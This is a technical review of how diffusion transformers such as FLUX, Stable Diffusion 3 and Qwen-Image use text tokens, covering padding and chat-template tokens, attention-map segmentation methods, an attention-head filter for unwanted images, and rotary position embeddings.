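Zeroing or scaling the text at a block treats all text tokens as one group, but only some of them represent words in the prompt. Others are padding, which fills the sequence to a fixed length, or parts of a chat template that newer models wrap around the prompt. Although neither kind describes the picture, in models with joint attention both can take in content inside the network and pass it to the image tokens.

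### What CLIP and T5 supply

OpenAI trained CLIP to place a caption's embedding close to that of its own image and far from those of other images. Its text encoder works from left to right, so each token can take in only the words before it. The end-of-text token comes after all the words, and training compares it with the image, so it comes to represent the whole prompt. *Padding Tone* (Toker et al., 2025) reports that generating images from this token alone lowered the CLIP score only from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2.

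Google trained T5 on text alone by having it fill in missing stretches of a passage. Its encoder lets every token attend to the tokens on both sides. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) credits CLIP with capturing general visual concepts and style, and T5 with capturing syntax, spatial constraints and spelling.

A 2024 test of Stable Diffusion 3 without T5 supports the part about spelling, since the writing in images suffered most and prompt following only slightly. Esser and colleagues tested whether users could leave T5 out because it took up 19 GB of GPU memory, while the two CLIP encoders together took up only about 3 GB. *Stable Diffusion 3*, Stability AI's announcement of these results, recommends keeping T5 for images that contain writing.

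Training randomly blanked the text encoders, which prepared the model to run without T5, so general breakage is unlikely to explain why it renders written text less well without T5. Prompt following fell only slightly, which gives little support to the textbook's claim about spatial constraints, though the judges didn't rate spatial constraints separately. FLUX.1 depends more heavily on T5 because it receives only a pooled vector from CLIP, not CLIP tokens.

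### Language models as text encoders

Newer systems take their text tokens from the hidden states of a language model or a vision-language model. Qwen-Image, for example, uses Qwen2.5-VL. *GRAN-TED* (2025) attributes this shift to these models' better grasp of instructions and of how the parts of a scene fit together. But *Exploring the Deep Fusion of Large Language Models and Diffusion Transformers* (Tang, Zheng et al., 2025) argues that because a language model is trained to predict the next word, its last layer specializes in that prediction and doesn't represent the text well.

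In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 versions of Stable Diffusion 2 with 12 text encoders, keeping the U-Net design and training recipe the same. GPT-4o then scored how well their images matched 1,600 prompts.

| Encoder | Layers used | Overall | Prompts with comparisons | Prompts with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
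| CLIP | last | 0.622 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| T5 | last | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| T5 | average of all | 0.747 | 0.736 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B | last | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| Mistral-7B | layer 15 of 33 | 0.725 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B | average of all | 0.769 | 0.716 | 0.630 |

The averages in the table normalize each layer's hidden state h_i first, so that layers with large values don't dominate:

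c = (1/N) · Σ LayerNorm(h_i)

Without the normalization, Mistral's average scored only 0.731. Mistral's last layer did worse than T5, as Tang and colleagues' argument predicts, but its layers together did better. CLIP's low scores are harder to interpret because this version has less than a tenth of T5's parameters, so its size may matter as much as its training. The results also come from U-Nets. Qwen-Image uses the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL, but its blocks have their own weights for text, so they may be able to rework that layer's states.

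*Playground v3* (2024) avoids choosing a layer by connecting each block of the image model to the matching layer of the language model. Tang and colleagues study a version of this design in which image tokens attend to text tokens but text tokens can't attend to the image. The text keys and values therefore stay constant throughout sampling, and no text token can pick up image content, whereas every text token in an MM-DiT can.

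### Padding at the encoder's output

FLUX.1 normally pads its T5 sequence to 512 tokens, so a 20-token prompt gets 492 padding tokens. Language models mask out their padding, but image generators usually process it like any other text. Toker and colleagues tested whether six generators use the padding.

Their *encoder intervention* needs two encodings, one of the padded prompt and one of a sequence that consists entirely of padding. The second gives *clean padding*, which has never been in contact with the prompt. They then build two mixed sequences:

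prompt only = [prompt tokens from the full encoding, clean padding]

padding only = [clean padding, padding from the full encoding]

If the encoder has stored part of the prompt in the padding, the padding-only sequence should still produce an image related to the prompt. Clean padding is a better replacement than zeros because it has the length and typical values of real encoder output.

Each condition has 5,000 images, generated from 500 prompts. The table gives the KID, a distance between two sets of images, between each condition's images and those generated with the full encoding. A lower KID means the two sets are closer.

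| Model | Text encoder | Prompt only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX schnell | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | fine-tuned with the image model | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, the padding holds almost no information about the prompt. This is also true of SDXL, which has frozen encoders. In LDM, an early latent diffusion model with a BERT text encoder, the padding holds part of the prompt's information. In LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net, the padding holds more of the information needed to generate the image than the prompt's words do.

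Toker and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A frozen encoder cannot adapt to the image generator's use of its padding, while a trained one can learn to store content there. Two models are a small sample, but LLaMA-UNet allows a more direct test because its fine-tuning is stored in a separate set of weights. When Toker and colleagues gradually reduced the strength of those weights, fewer padding tokens contained useful content. The padding nearest the prompt also held the most content. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

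### Padding inside the diffusion model

In a cross-attention model, the text doesn't change inside the network, so padding that is empty when it leaves the encoder stays empty. In an MM-DiT, padding tokens can pick up information from the prompt and the image at each block, and image tokens can retrieve it in later blocks.

To test for this, Toker and colleagues moved the swap into the network. Their *diffusion intervention* runs the full prompt and the clean padding side by side. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, it replaces the chosen text tokens with their counterparts from the clean run. These are the results for FLUX, with both columns measured by CLIP:

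| Text tokens kept from the full run | Similarity to the original image | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Prompt tokens | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| All padding | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| First fifth of the padding | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Next fifth of the padding | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Padding alone now produces an image that clearly resembles the original, although the same padding was useless at the encoder's output. The resemblance probably doesn't come from the pooled CLIP vector, since padding alone produced hardly any match with the prompt in FLUX's encoder test.

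The padding seems to encode the picture's look more than its subject. For a prompt about a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch, padding alone produced a cozy style but matched the prompt poorly. For a prompt about two dogs writing poetry, it kept some visual features but lost the writing. Replacing the padding changed the picture without lowering its match with the prompt, so FLUX doesn't need padding content to get the subject right.

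The models therefore treat padding in three ways. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL ignore it, LDM and LLaMA-UNet fill it with information during text encoding, and FLUX does so during image generation. Toker and colleagues group Stable Diffusion 3 with FLUX, though the table gives scores for FLUX and not for Stable Diffusion 3. They compare the filled padding to registers, which are tokens that a network uses to store information.

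Their intervention can't show where the content comes from, because the padding in the full run has access to both the prompt and the image. *Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of segmentation in diffusion transformers, suggests that it comes from the image. When the study generated images without a prompt, the attention of individual padding tokens still fell on distinct, meaningful regions. The padding could only have matched these regions through the image, although attention maps alone don't prove that it stored anything.

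Removing the padding is a harsher change than replacing it. In Toker and colleagues' examples, FLUX without padding often missed important details, and a prompt about a boy's visit to the zoo produced vague animal shapes or a cross between a giraffe and a horse. *KnapFormer* (2025) found that FLUX.1-dev at a low resolution often shifted the image layout to the right when the T5 padding was missing. Some of this damage probably occurs because the model was rarely or never trained on sequences of that length. *KnapFormer* suggests leaving padding out during training instead of removing it afterwards.

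*ASemConsist* (2025), a paper on keeping a character consistent across images, offers another explanation for why padding matters in FLUX. It finds that one direction unrelated to the prompt dominates T5's padding embeddings, yet altering these embeddings changes FLUX's images. It attributes this to FLUX getting its text tokens only from T5, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 has other encoders that can compensate. This may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why the padding comes to resemble a particular picture inside the network.

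### Attention to the chat template

Qwen-Image places the prompt in a chat template as the user's message, after a system message with an instruction to describe the image's colours, shapes and other properties. After encoding, the pipeline discards everything before the prompt. That leaves the prompt's tokens and five template tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

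In July 2026, researchers at Nanjing University, Alibaba and Zhejiang University reported in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that these five tokens attract much of the image tokens' attention. For the prompt "An apple", 23% of the image tokens' total attention went to the template and 2% to the two words. The next table shows how attention from image tokens to text tokens is divided in Qwen-Image, averaged over heads, blocks and timesteps.

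| Prompts | Average number of prompt tokens | Share of attention to text that goes to the template | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (in Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

A template token gets six to seven times as much attention as a prompt token in every case, but the template as a whole gets more attention than the prompt only when the prompt is short. Most of the attention to the template goes to the end-of-turn marker, making it an *attention sink*, a token that receives far more attention than its content would suggest.

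The researchers found template sinks in other models too. FLUX.2 keeps its system message, so it has 33 template tokens. These received 92% of the attention to text on GenEval prompts, but they also make up about 80% of the text tokens. The most-attended token in FLUX.2 was often the word "that" in the system message. In Krea-2-Turbo, which has only single-stream blocks, template tokens received 67% of the attention to text.

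### What the template tokens contain

The template tokens follow the prompt in a left-to-right language model, so the encoder could have stored the prompt in them, but it evidently stores very little there. Replacing the template tokens of 40 prompts with their average over 100 other prompts gave images with a median similarity to the originals of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93. A few images changed their object or number, but classifier-free guidance mostly restored them.

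The researchers also blocked the template tokens' attention inside the diffusion model, using a distilled version of Qwen-Image that needs only two steps and running it for one. They blocked attention to one group of tokens at a time, first in the first block alone and then in more blocks. When the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, the apple stayed almost the same. When they couldn't attend to the image, the apple remained if only the first block was affected but disappeared once the second was too. The researchers conclude that the prompt's content enters the image tokens in the first block and passes from there to the template tokens in the second. Later blocks can then read it from the template tokens.

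The result shows that the template tokens need access to the image, but it is weaker evidence that they store information about the apple. Blocking their attention to the image makes them attend only to text, which could give them unusual values. Image tokens attend heavily to the template tokens in later blocks, so those values could disturb the whole picture.

Another of their experiments shows this weakness. They copied the template tokens' queries, keys and values from a run on "A banana" into a run on "An apple". Copying them in a fraction of the blocks changed the picture drastically, while copying the prompt tokens did almost nothing until nearly all blocks had received the copies. Both swaps pushed the picture towards the portrait of a person that the model generates from an empty prompt, and neither produced a banana. If the template tokens specified the object, copying them from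 the banana run should have made the picture more like a banana. The researchers themselves conclude that part of the object's identity lies in the prompt tokens and especially in the image tokens.

Copying whole attention heads, including the image tokens' queries, keys and values, did produce a banana. Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt failed to produce one, while starting with those that attend least produced one after about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads. Strong attention to the prompt is therefore a poor guide to which heads determine the object. This test can't isolate the template's effect, because the copied heads also brought in image features from the banana run.

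The same lesson holds when heads are missing. The researchers switched off 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured GenEval, which was 76.1 for the intact model:

| Heads switched off | GenEval |
|---|---|
| Those that attend most to the prompt | 75.5 |
| Those that attend most to the template | 69.6 |
| Random | 51.3 |

The model can evidently do without most of its direct attention to the prompt late in sampling. Heads that attend to the template matter more than those that attend to the prompt, as the register account predicts, but much less than random heads. The random set probably included heads that connect image tokens to one another, and switching off even a few of these broke the picture into incoherent patches. The test doesn't alter the early steps, so it doesn't show that the model can do without the prompt heads when it first determines what object to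 generate.

### Reading attention maps word by word

These results make it harder to treat the attention map for "dog" as a record of where the model used that word, as is the practice with U-Nets. The practice still has some support at the encoder's output. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) replaced all but one token with clean padding in FLUX schnell and checked what the remaining token produced. For 89% of the words and phrases they tested, at least one token was enough to generate the right thing.

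Usually only one or two of a phrase's tokens had this effect. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. Among phrases of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens failed to produce the phrase's meaning. When such tokens were removed, 98.9% of successful images stayed successful, and the failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. A map averaged over the tokens of "pelican" therefore mixes one informative token with two that could be removed with little effect.

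Kaplan and colleagues found that meaning also passed from one phrase to another in 11% of 15,950 pairs. In "a pool by a table", for example, the token for "pool" produced an image of a pool table even when used alone. The location of such a token's map would be weak evidence of whether the model had interpreted the word correctly.

Every word enters Stable Diffusion 3's token sequence twice. Esser and colleagues join the two CLIP encoders' vectors for each token into one vector of 2,048 numbers, pad it with zeros to 4,096, and place the T5 tokens after the CLIP tokens. "Dog" therefore has a CLIP token and a separate T5 token, and a map for one of them shows only part of the attention to the word.

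Joint attention then moves content away from the words. On GenEval prompts, attention maps for the words alone leave out about three quarters of Qwen-Image's attention to text, and rescaling those maps to sum to 1 hides the omission. Methods such as Attend-and-Excite, which strengthen attention to a neglected word, assume that the word's own token holds the subject. Toker and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when padding holds part of the meaning.

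Experiments that block attention face the same problem. If a researcher blocks attention to "dog" from block 10 onwards and a dog still appears, the image tokens may already have stored that information, or they may be getting it from padding or template tokens that received it earlier. Blocking those tokens too would separate the two explanations only if the model could still produce a normal image without them, since they also act as attention sinks. Replacing them with versions from a neutral prompt, as Toker and colleagues do with clean padding, removes the content but keeps the tokens in place.

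## Concept maps and the layers that ground words (from 2025)

An attention map for a prompt word doesn't reliably show where a diffusion transformer used that word. Researchers still want to know which parts of an image the model treats as dog or sky, and two methods from 2025 map this. ConceptAttention, from Helbling and colleagues, compares attention outputs, while *Seg4Diff* uses the attention weights of a single well-chosen block. Both papers test their maps as *segmentations* by measuring how well they match object outlines that people have drawn.

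### Adding concept words without changing the image

In an MM-DiT, the vector for a word changes at every block, so a word has to pass through the network before researchers can compare it with the image deep inside. Adding it to the prompt would change the picture. ConceptAttention avoids this by sending extra words through the network in a separate stream that can't affect the image:

1. The user chooses a few single-token words, such as "dog" and "grass", and T5 encodes each one separately from the prompt.
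2. At each double-stream block, the method normalizes these concept vectors and multiplies them by the block's own text matrices to get queries, keys and values. Nothing needs training.
3. The concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another: O_concept = softmax(Q_concept · [K_image, K_concept]ᵀ) · [V_image, V_concept].
4. The image and prompt tokens go through ordinary joint attention and can't attend to the concept tokens, so the image stays the same.
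5. The block's text output matrix, gates and feed-forward network turn O_concept into an update, which the method adds to the concepts' own residual stream. The next block starts from the result.
6. The method takes the dot product of each image token's attention output o_x with each concept's attention output o_c. A softmax over the concepts turns these into scores that sum to 1 for each patch.

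The last step is

score(x, c) = exp(o_x · o_c) / Σ exp(o_x · o_c′), summed over all listed concepts c′

The final map for a concept is the average of its scores over the chosen blocks.

Suppose the outputs had only two dimensions, with o_dog = (2, 0) and o_grass = (0, 2). Three patches might then give these results at one block:

| Patch | Its output | Dot product with "dog" | Dot product with "grass" | Score for "dog" | Score for "grass" |
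|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1.5, 0.2) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Lawn | (0.3, 1.4) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Paw in the grass | (0.8, 0.7) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If a second block gave "dog" scores of 0.85, 0.06 and 0.75, the averages would be 0.89, 0.08 and 0.65. Helbling and colleagues turn such a map into a mask for one object by keeping the patches that score above the map's mean. Here the mean is 0.54, so the mask includes the fur and the paw.

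### Segmentation scores on FLUX schnell

Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs instead of generated images. They encoded each photograph as latents, added noise up to timestep 500 of 1,000, and ran FLUX schnell on the result. They averaged the maps from the last 10 double-stream layers, but they count 18 such layers instead of 19, so it is unclear exactly which ten they used.

The table gives *mIoU* in percent. This is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images, each with one main object. Pascal VOC (VOC below) is a dataset of everyday scenes. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and TextSpan is a method for interpreting CLIP.

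| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | VOC, one class per image | VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | FLUX schnell | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 56.24 | 38.10 |
| DAAM | SDXL (U-Net) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 64.33 | not applicable |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX schnell | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

ConceptAttention only slightly outperforms DINO on ImageNet-Segmentation, but DINO's maps can't distinguish named classes, so it can't be evaluated on the last test, which assigns each patch to the class with the highest score. On that test, ConceptAttention's result is nearly double that of raw attention.

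Part of that advantage comes from how the scores become a mask. The paper also reports *mAP*, which measures how well a map ranks object patches above background patches, regardless of the cutoff. On single-class VOC images, raw attention has an mAP of 89.08 and ConceptAttention 90.19. Raw attention therefore ranks the patches almost as well, and most of its 22-point deficit in mIoU arises because a cutoff at the mean suits its scores poorly.

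The paper's ablations vary the vectors that the method compares and the tokens that the concepts attend to. These are the mIoU scores on ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Full method, comparing attention outputs | 71.04 |
| Outputs without the softmax over concepts | 64.95 |
| Raw attention instead of outputs | 59.90 |
| Value vectors instead of outputs | 29.68 |
| Concepts attend only to the image | 61.96 |
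| Concepts attend only to one another | 34.85 |
| Concepts attend to nothing | 35.72 |

Attention to the image clearly matters most. Letting concepts attend to one another adds nine points if they also attend to the image, and doesn't help otherwise. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention between concepts pushes them apart and makes them less redundant, but they don't test this explanation directly.

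Deeper double-stream layers gave better maps, and combining all layers beat using any single one. A moderate amount of noise also worked better than almost none, although noise hides part of the photograph. The network was trained to infer the content of noisy images, and a nearly clean input leaves less to infer.

### Why outputs may localize better than weights

The dot product in step 6 contains more than a match between a word and a patch. If a concept gives weight a_j to token j, and a patch gives weight b_i to token i, then

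o_x · o_c = Σ_i Σ_j b_i · a_j · (v_i · v_j)

A patch scores highly for a concept when the two attend to tokens with similar values. Suppose "dog" attends mainly to the dog's face. A patch on the dog's back may match the word poorly, but if it attends to the rest of the dog, its output will resemble the output for "dog". The concept vector comes to represent this particular dog, and the patch's output averages over related patches, which smooths out noise in the map.

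The ablations fit this account. Value vectors alone fail, probably because different matrices compute them for text and image, and nothing in training makes the two directly comparable. After attention, the outputs for concepts and patches both include image values. If the concepts can't attend to the image, their outputs lack that shared content and mIoU falls by half. Attention outputs, unlike maps of attention weights, also depend on the length of the value vectors.

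The raw attention maps may have done badly in this comparison partly because they came from the weaker direction of attention. Helbling and colleagues define them by matching prompt queries with image keys, which is the text-reads-image direction. When *Seg4Diff* compared the two directions in Stable Diffusion 3, image-reads-text maps covered whole objects, whereas text-reads-image maps were often partial or faint.

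### Known classes and listed words

Segmentation is a useful test because the outlines come from people who knew nothing about the model. But for ImageNet-Segmentation and the single-class VOC images, Helbling and colleagues give ConceptAttention the name of the class present, shortening names such as "Maltese dog" to "dog" so that they fit into one token. They also supply a fixed list of background words, such as "background", "grass" and "sky". The test therefore shows that the model can locate an object when given its class, which is easier than recognizing the object without that information.

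A word's score depends on which other words are listed, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. If the example above also included "puppy" with the same output vector as "dog", the fur patch's score for "dog" would fall from 0.93 to 0.48, with no change in the image. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measured this dependence in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. When the list contained all the VOC classes, ConceptAttention's mIoU on single-concept maps was 64.5, compared with the 76.45 that Helbling and colleagues had reported with a short list.

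Their remedy uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. It computes a concept's map with many different subsets of the other words and averages the results, giving each subset size the same total weight. This raised the score to 76.8. For images with several concepts, it raised mIoU from 47.6 to 55.3, and on the harder COCO dataset from 35.0 to 39.0. All the subsets use vectors stored from one pass through the network, so the gains come from information the network had already computed. Without this correction, a map for "dog" may be faint only because the user also listed a similar word.

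A good mask also doesn't show that the model used the word to make the image. In ConceptAttention, the concept tokens can't affect the image because no image token can attend to them. A map for "dog" shows which patches contain something that matches "dog", even if the prompt never mentioned a dog. The map is closer to a probe than to a record of how the prompt affected the image, although it needs no training.

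That makes ConceptAttention more useful for finding objects than for explaining how the model generated them. *MMDiff* (2026) uses the separate concept stream to get maps for tasks such as segmentation. *RefAM* (2025) notes that ConceptAttention was meant for interpretation, and builds its own segmentation method on attention weights. It adds stop words to the text to draw attention away from the background, and reports better scores than the interpretability methods on the same two datasets. This is further evidence that attention weights can locate objects well once something else absorbs the background attention.

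### The grounding layer in Stable Diffusion 3

*Seg4Diff* looks for the blocks in which the prompt's words act on particular regions of the image, which it calls *semantic grounding expert* layers. The main analysis uses 50 prompts from DrawBench and Stable Diffusion 3 without T5.

Image tokens gave text far more than its proportional share of their attention, while text tokens attended mostly to one another. The researchers therefore focused on attention from image to text. To compare blocks, they reduced the queries, keys and values to their main directions of variation and plotted them over the image. In most blocks the patterns mainly followed position, but in block 9 the patches of an object formed a clear group. Block 9 also had much longer value vectors for text than for the image, so a word contributed more than a patch with the same attention weight.

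To segment a photograph, they add noise to its latents and prompt the model with the names of the objects in it, such as "car mountain sky water". They then average the image-reads-text weights over all heads in one block and label each location with the class name that has the highest weight. Block 9 produced the best masks, and the middle blocks generally did better than early or late ones.

Individual attention heads in block 9 often covered only part of an object. For the word "bear", some attended to the ears and others to the legs, and averaging their maps showed the whole animal. Some heads in blocks 7 and 8 also segmented objects well and had long value vectors for image tokens. The researchers suggest that these heads pick out objects before block 9 connects them to words, but they didn't run interventions to test this order.

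### Outputs and weights compared

With Stable Diffusion 3, this method reached 89.2 mIoU on VOC under the paper's own protocol, which leaves out the background and lists only the classes present. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.7 for the same method and dataset. Scores from different papers can therefore differ more because of the protocol than the method.

The comparison is still useful because both methods went through the same evaluation. ConceptAttention ran on FLUX schnell, and *Seg4Diff*'s method ran on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

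| Dataset | ConceptAttention, mIoU | Seg4Diff, mIoU | ConceptAttention, mAP | Seg4Diff, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 52.7 | 46.7 | 71.1 | 81.8 |
| Pascal Context | 44.6 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 66.1 |
| ADE20K | 22.2 | 35.0 | 34.1 | 53.9 |
| Cityscapes | 19.0 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 44.7 |
| COCO-Object | 31.3 | 31.1 | 56.9 | 67.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 30.8 | 29.4 | 37.4 | 45.8 |

Attention weights rank patches better on all six datasets and give better masks on three. This counts against a general rule that outputs localize better than weights, but it doesn't establish the opposite, because the models differ. *Seg4Diff* reports that its method's mIoU on ADE20K fell from 34.2 on Stable Diffusion 3 to 23.9 on FLUX.1-dev. That drop could account for most of the method's lead over ConceptAttention on that dataset. Running both methods on the same model would settle the question.

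Chakraborty and colleagues argue that both methods lose information that the model has. They average maps over several noise levels, compare patches with typical patches of each class from other photographs, and spread scores between patches with similar features. Together these steps raised ConceptAttention's mIoU on VOC from 52.7 to 57.4 and *Seg4Diff*'s from 46.7 to 53.2. Most of ConceptAttention's gain came from spreading scores, which alone raised it to 56.4. That step fills holes in a mask. Its success shows that the features group an object's patches together, but it doesn't show that the model ties the word to the object more precisely than the original map suggested.

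### Blurring the attention to words

Unlike ConceptAttention's evaluation, *Seg4Diff* includes an intervention. The researchers took one block at a time, blurred its image-reads-text weights across neighbouring text tokens, and generated the images again. The blur replaces each token's weight with an average over five adjacent tokens, including itself. With the width they chose, all five count almost equally, so "dog" keeps about a fifth of its own weight and the rest goes to the tokens around it. The total weight on text stays the same.

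Blurring block 9 produced images unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other blocks did only minor damage and mostly preserved the content. Automatic measures of similarity to the original image also dropped noticeably at block 9. Blurring is a more specific test than removing a block, because it doesn't change image-reads-image attention or the amount of attention to text. The result agrees with Avrahami and colleagues' finding that blocks 7 to 9 of this model are vital, although *Seg4Diff* uses both "9th layer" and "layer 9", so the two numberings may differ by one.

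The blur is not fully independent of the earlier measurements, however. It changes the attention output by the change in weights times the text value vectors, which are unusually long in block 9, so the same blur disturbs the image tokens more there. It may also move weight from tokens such as the start-of-text marker onto neighbouring words, which would add content as well as blur it. The result still shows that the image depends on which words get the attention in block 9. But, like removing blocks one at a time, it can't show that the other blocks contribute little.

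The researchers also used the blurred prediction for guidance. At each step, they pushed the normal prediction away from the one made with blurred attention in block 9:

v̂ = v + s · (v − v(blurred)), with s greater than 0

This visibly improved their example images. The second prediction keeps the prompt, unlike in classifier-free guidance, and loses only the precise link between words and regions in one block.

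### Training the grounding layer

If the maps in block 9 control what appears where, making them more accurate should improve the images. To test this, the *Seg4Diff* researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 10,000 images with object masks, a method they call MAGNET. They kept the original weights frozen and trained small added matrices in every layer, with the loss

L = L_velocity + λ · L_mask

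L_mask pairs each true mask with the block 9 attention map that fits it best, then penalizes the differences between them. The pairing ignores class names, so the loss trains maps to follow the outline of some object but doesn't train the model to match that object to the right word.

With training images from COCO, mIoU rose from 62.0 to 62.9 on COCO-Object and from 49.0 to 51.2 on Pascal Context, but fell from 26.5 to 26.0 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. With images from SA-1B, a large segmentation dataset, the scores barely changed.

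The effect on generated images was also small. Training on COCO raised the CLIP score for COCO captions from 26.06 to 26.23. On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, the texture score rose from 0.720 to 0.726, but the score for two-dimensional spatial relations fell from 0.244 to 0.230. The spatial score should have improved if fine-tuning had given the model better control over where objects go.

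The tables compare MAGNET only with the model before fine-tuning. A model trained on the same captioned images without L_mask might have improved as much, so these results are weak evidence that sharper maps cause better images.

### Middle blocks or late ones

The apparent conflict between the peak at block 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 and Helbling and colleagues' finding that later double-stream layers do better comes mostly from comparing different models. *Seg4Diff* again found the strongest grounding at block 9 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but at blocks 12 and 17 of the 19 double-stream blocks in FLUX.1-dev. Both papers therefore place the strongest grounding in the later double-stream blocks of FLUX.

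"Later" is also relative to the blocks studied. ConceptAttention uses only the double-stream blocks, which make up the first third of FLUX, and *Seg4Diff*'s blur test on FLUX covers only those blocks too. A block near the end of that third is still well before the middle of the network. These results can't show whether the single-stream blocks tie words to regions better or worse.

The methods also measure different things. *Seg4Diff* blurs attention to particular words to find the blocks where the image depends on it, while ConceptAttention finds the blocks where a word's output resembles the outputs of the patches that depict it. The concept vectors take in more information from the image at every block, so their maps can improve with depth even if the prompt's words mostly affect the image in earlier blocks.

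Even within FLUX, scores rose and fell sharply from one layer to the next when Chakraborty and colleagues ran ConceptAttention separately on each double-stream layer from 10 to 18. Averaging over layers is therefore safer than picking one in advance, and a good score at a particular layer is weak evidence that the layer has a special role.

### Detecting unwanted content from attention heads

These maps can help catch prompts that are about to produce sexual or violent images, including prompts that suggest such content without naming it, which keyword filters miss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, do this by looking at how each text token draws attention across all 1,368 heads of FLUX.1-dev.

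For each head, they take the image-reads-text weights for one token and average the highest 5%, since most objects fill only part of an image. They call this average the head's *sensitivity* to that token. On 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For the word "nude", the sensitive heads were mostly in blocks 6 to 27, so strong attention to a word continues into the single-stream blocks.

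Setting the attention to "nude" to zero in the 5% of heads with the highest sensitivity removed the nudity from an example image, while doing the same in the 99% with the lowest sensitivity did not. This shows that a few heads can carry a word's influence, though only in one example. By contrast, in the test on Qwen-Image, switching off the heads that attended most to the prompt had little effect, but that test left the early steps unchanged.

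Zhang and colleagues then join a token's 1,368 sensitivities into one vector. A classifier that assigns each vector the class of its nearest neighbour identified the right object among the 100 kinds 98.73% of the time. This is a limited test of whether the vectors show what the model is about to draw, because each vector comes from the token that names the object and the classifier may only be recognizing the word.

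Their safety method compares every token's vector v with stored vectors for risky and safe concepts:

risk = max cos(v, risky) − max cos(v, safe)

When the risk is positive, the method lowers the image tokens' attention scores for that token before the softmax. It uses a looser criterion in heads that respond more to the risky concept than to safe ones, so it can catch words that are only mildly suspicious by themselves. The method updates the vectors during sampling and does not require training any part of the image model.

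The main measure is the number of detections by an automatic detector, as a percentage of the number without protection. On 100 explicit prompts, the method reduced this to 45.9%, compared with 61.3% for the best of six other methods. The detector also counts bare bellies and armpits, which made up just over half of the remaining detections. Human raters scored sexual content from 1 to 5, giving the unprotected images an average of 3.70 and the protected ones 2.39. For prompts about blood, horror, weapons and drugs, between 23% and 52% of the risky images remained. On ordinary prompts, the CLIP score fell only from 30.96 to 30.84, but generation took 8.2 seconds instead of 5.8.

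Prompts written to evade filters are a better test of whether the vectors capture more than individual words. The table shows the percentage of risky content that remained in four collections of such prompts.

| Protection | I2P | RAB | MMA | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 97.1 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Best of the six other methods | 50.7 | 97.3 | 36.1 | 61.8 |
| Attention-head vectors | 40.9 | 69.2 | 28.3 | 59.1 |

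The keyword filter is almost useless on three of the collections, but the attention-head vectors remove 41% to 72% of the risky content there, so they must respond to more than a list of forbidden words. The keyword filter works much better on RAB, whose prompts combine many explicit terms. The attention-head method also reduced detections in Qwen-Image to 38.0% on explicit prompts, so it isn't specific to FLUX. A substantial amount of unwanted content still gets through in both models.

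## Rotary embeddings: position versus content (from 2025)

In FLUX, the attention score between two image tokens depends on how well their contents match and how far apart they are in the image. In March 2025, *FreeFlux* examined which factor matters more in each layer.

Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer needs separate information about each patch's position. In a U-Net, the convolutions provide this. Stable Diffusion 3 adds a position code to the image tokens once, at the input. FLUX instead applies *rotary position embedding* (RoPE) to the queries and keys in every attention layer. Su and colleagues introduced RoPE for language models in 2021.

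### Rotating one pair of channels

RoPE splits each head's query and key into pairs of channels and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates pair j by the angle m · θ_j, where

θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

Here d is the number of channels and b is a fixed base, often 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian per position, and later pairs turn more slowly. For a query at position m and a key at position n, Mikaeili, Patashnik and colleagues (2026), in *Untwisting RoPE*, write the contribution of one pair to the score as

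‖q_j‖ · ‖k_j‖ · cos(α_j + (n − m) · θ_j)

The angle α_j between the two arrows before rotation depends on content. Position enters only through the offset n − m.

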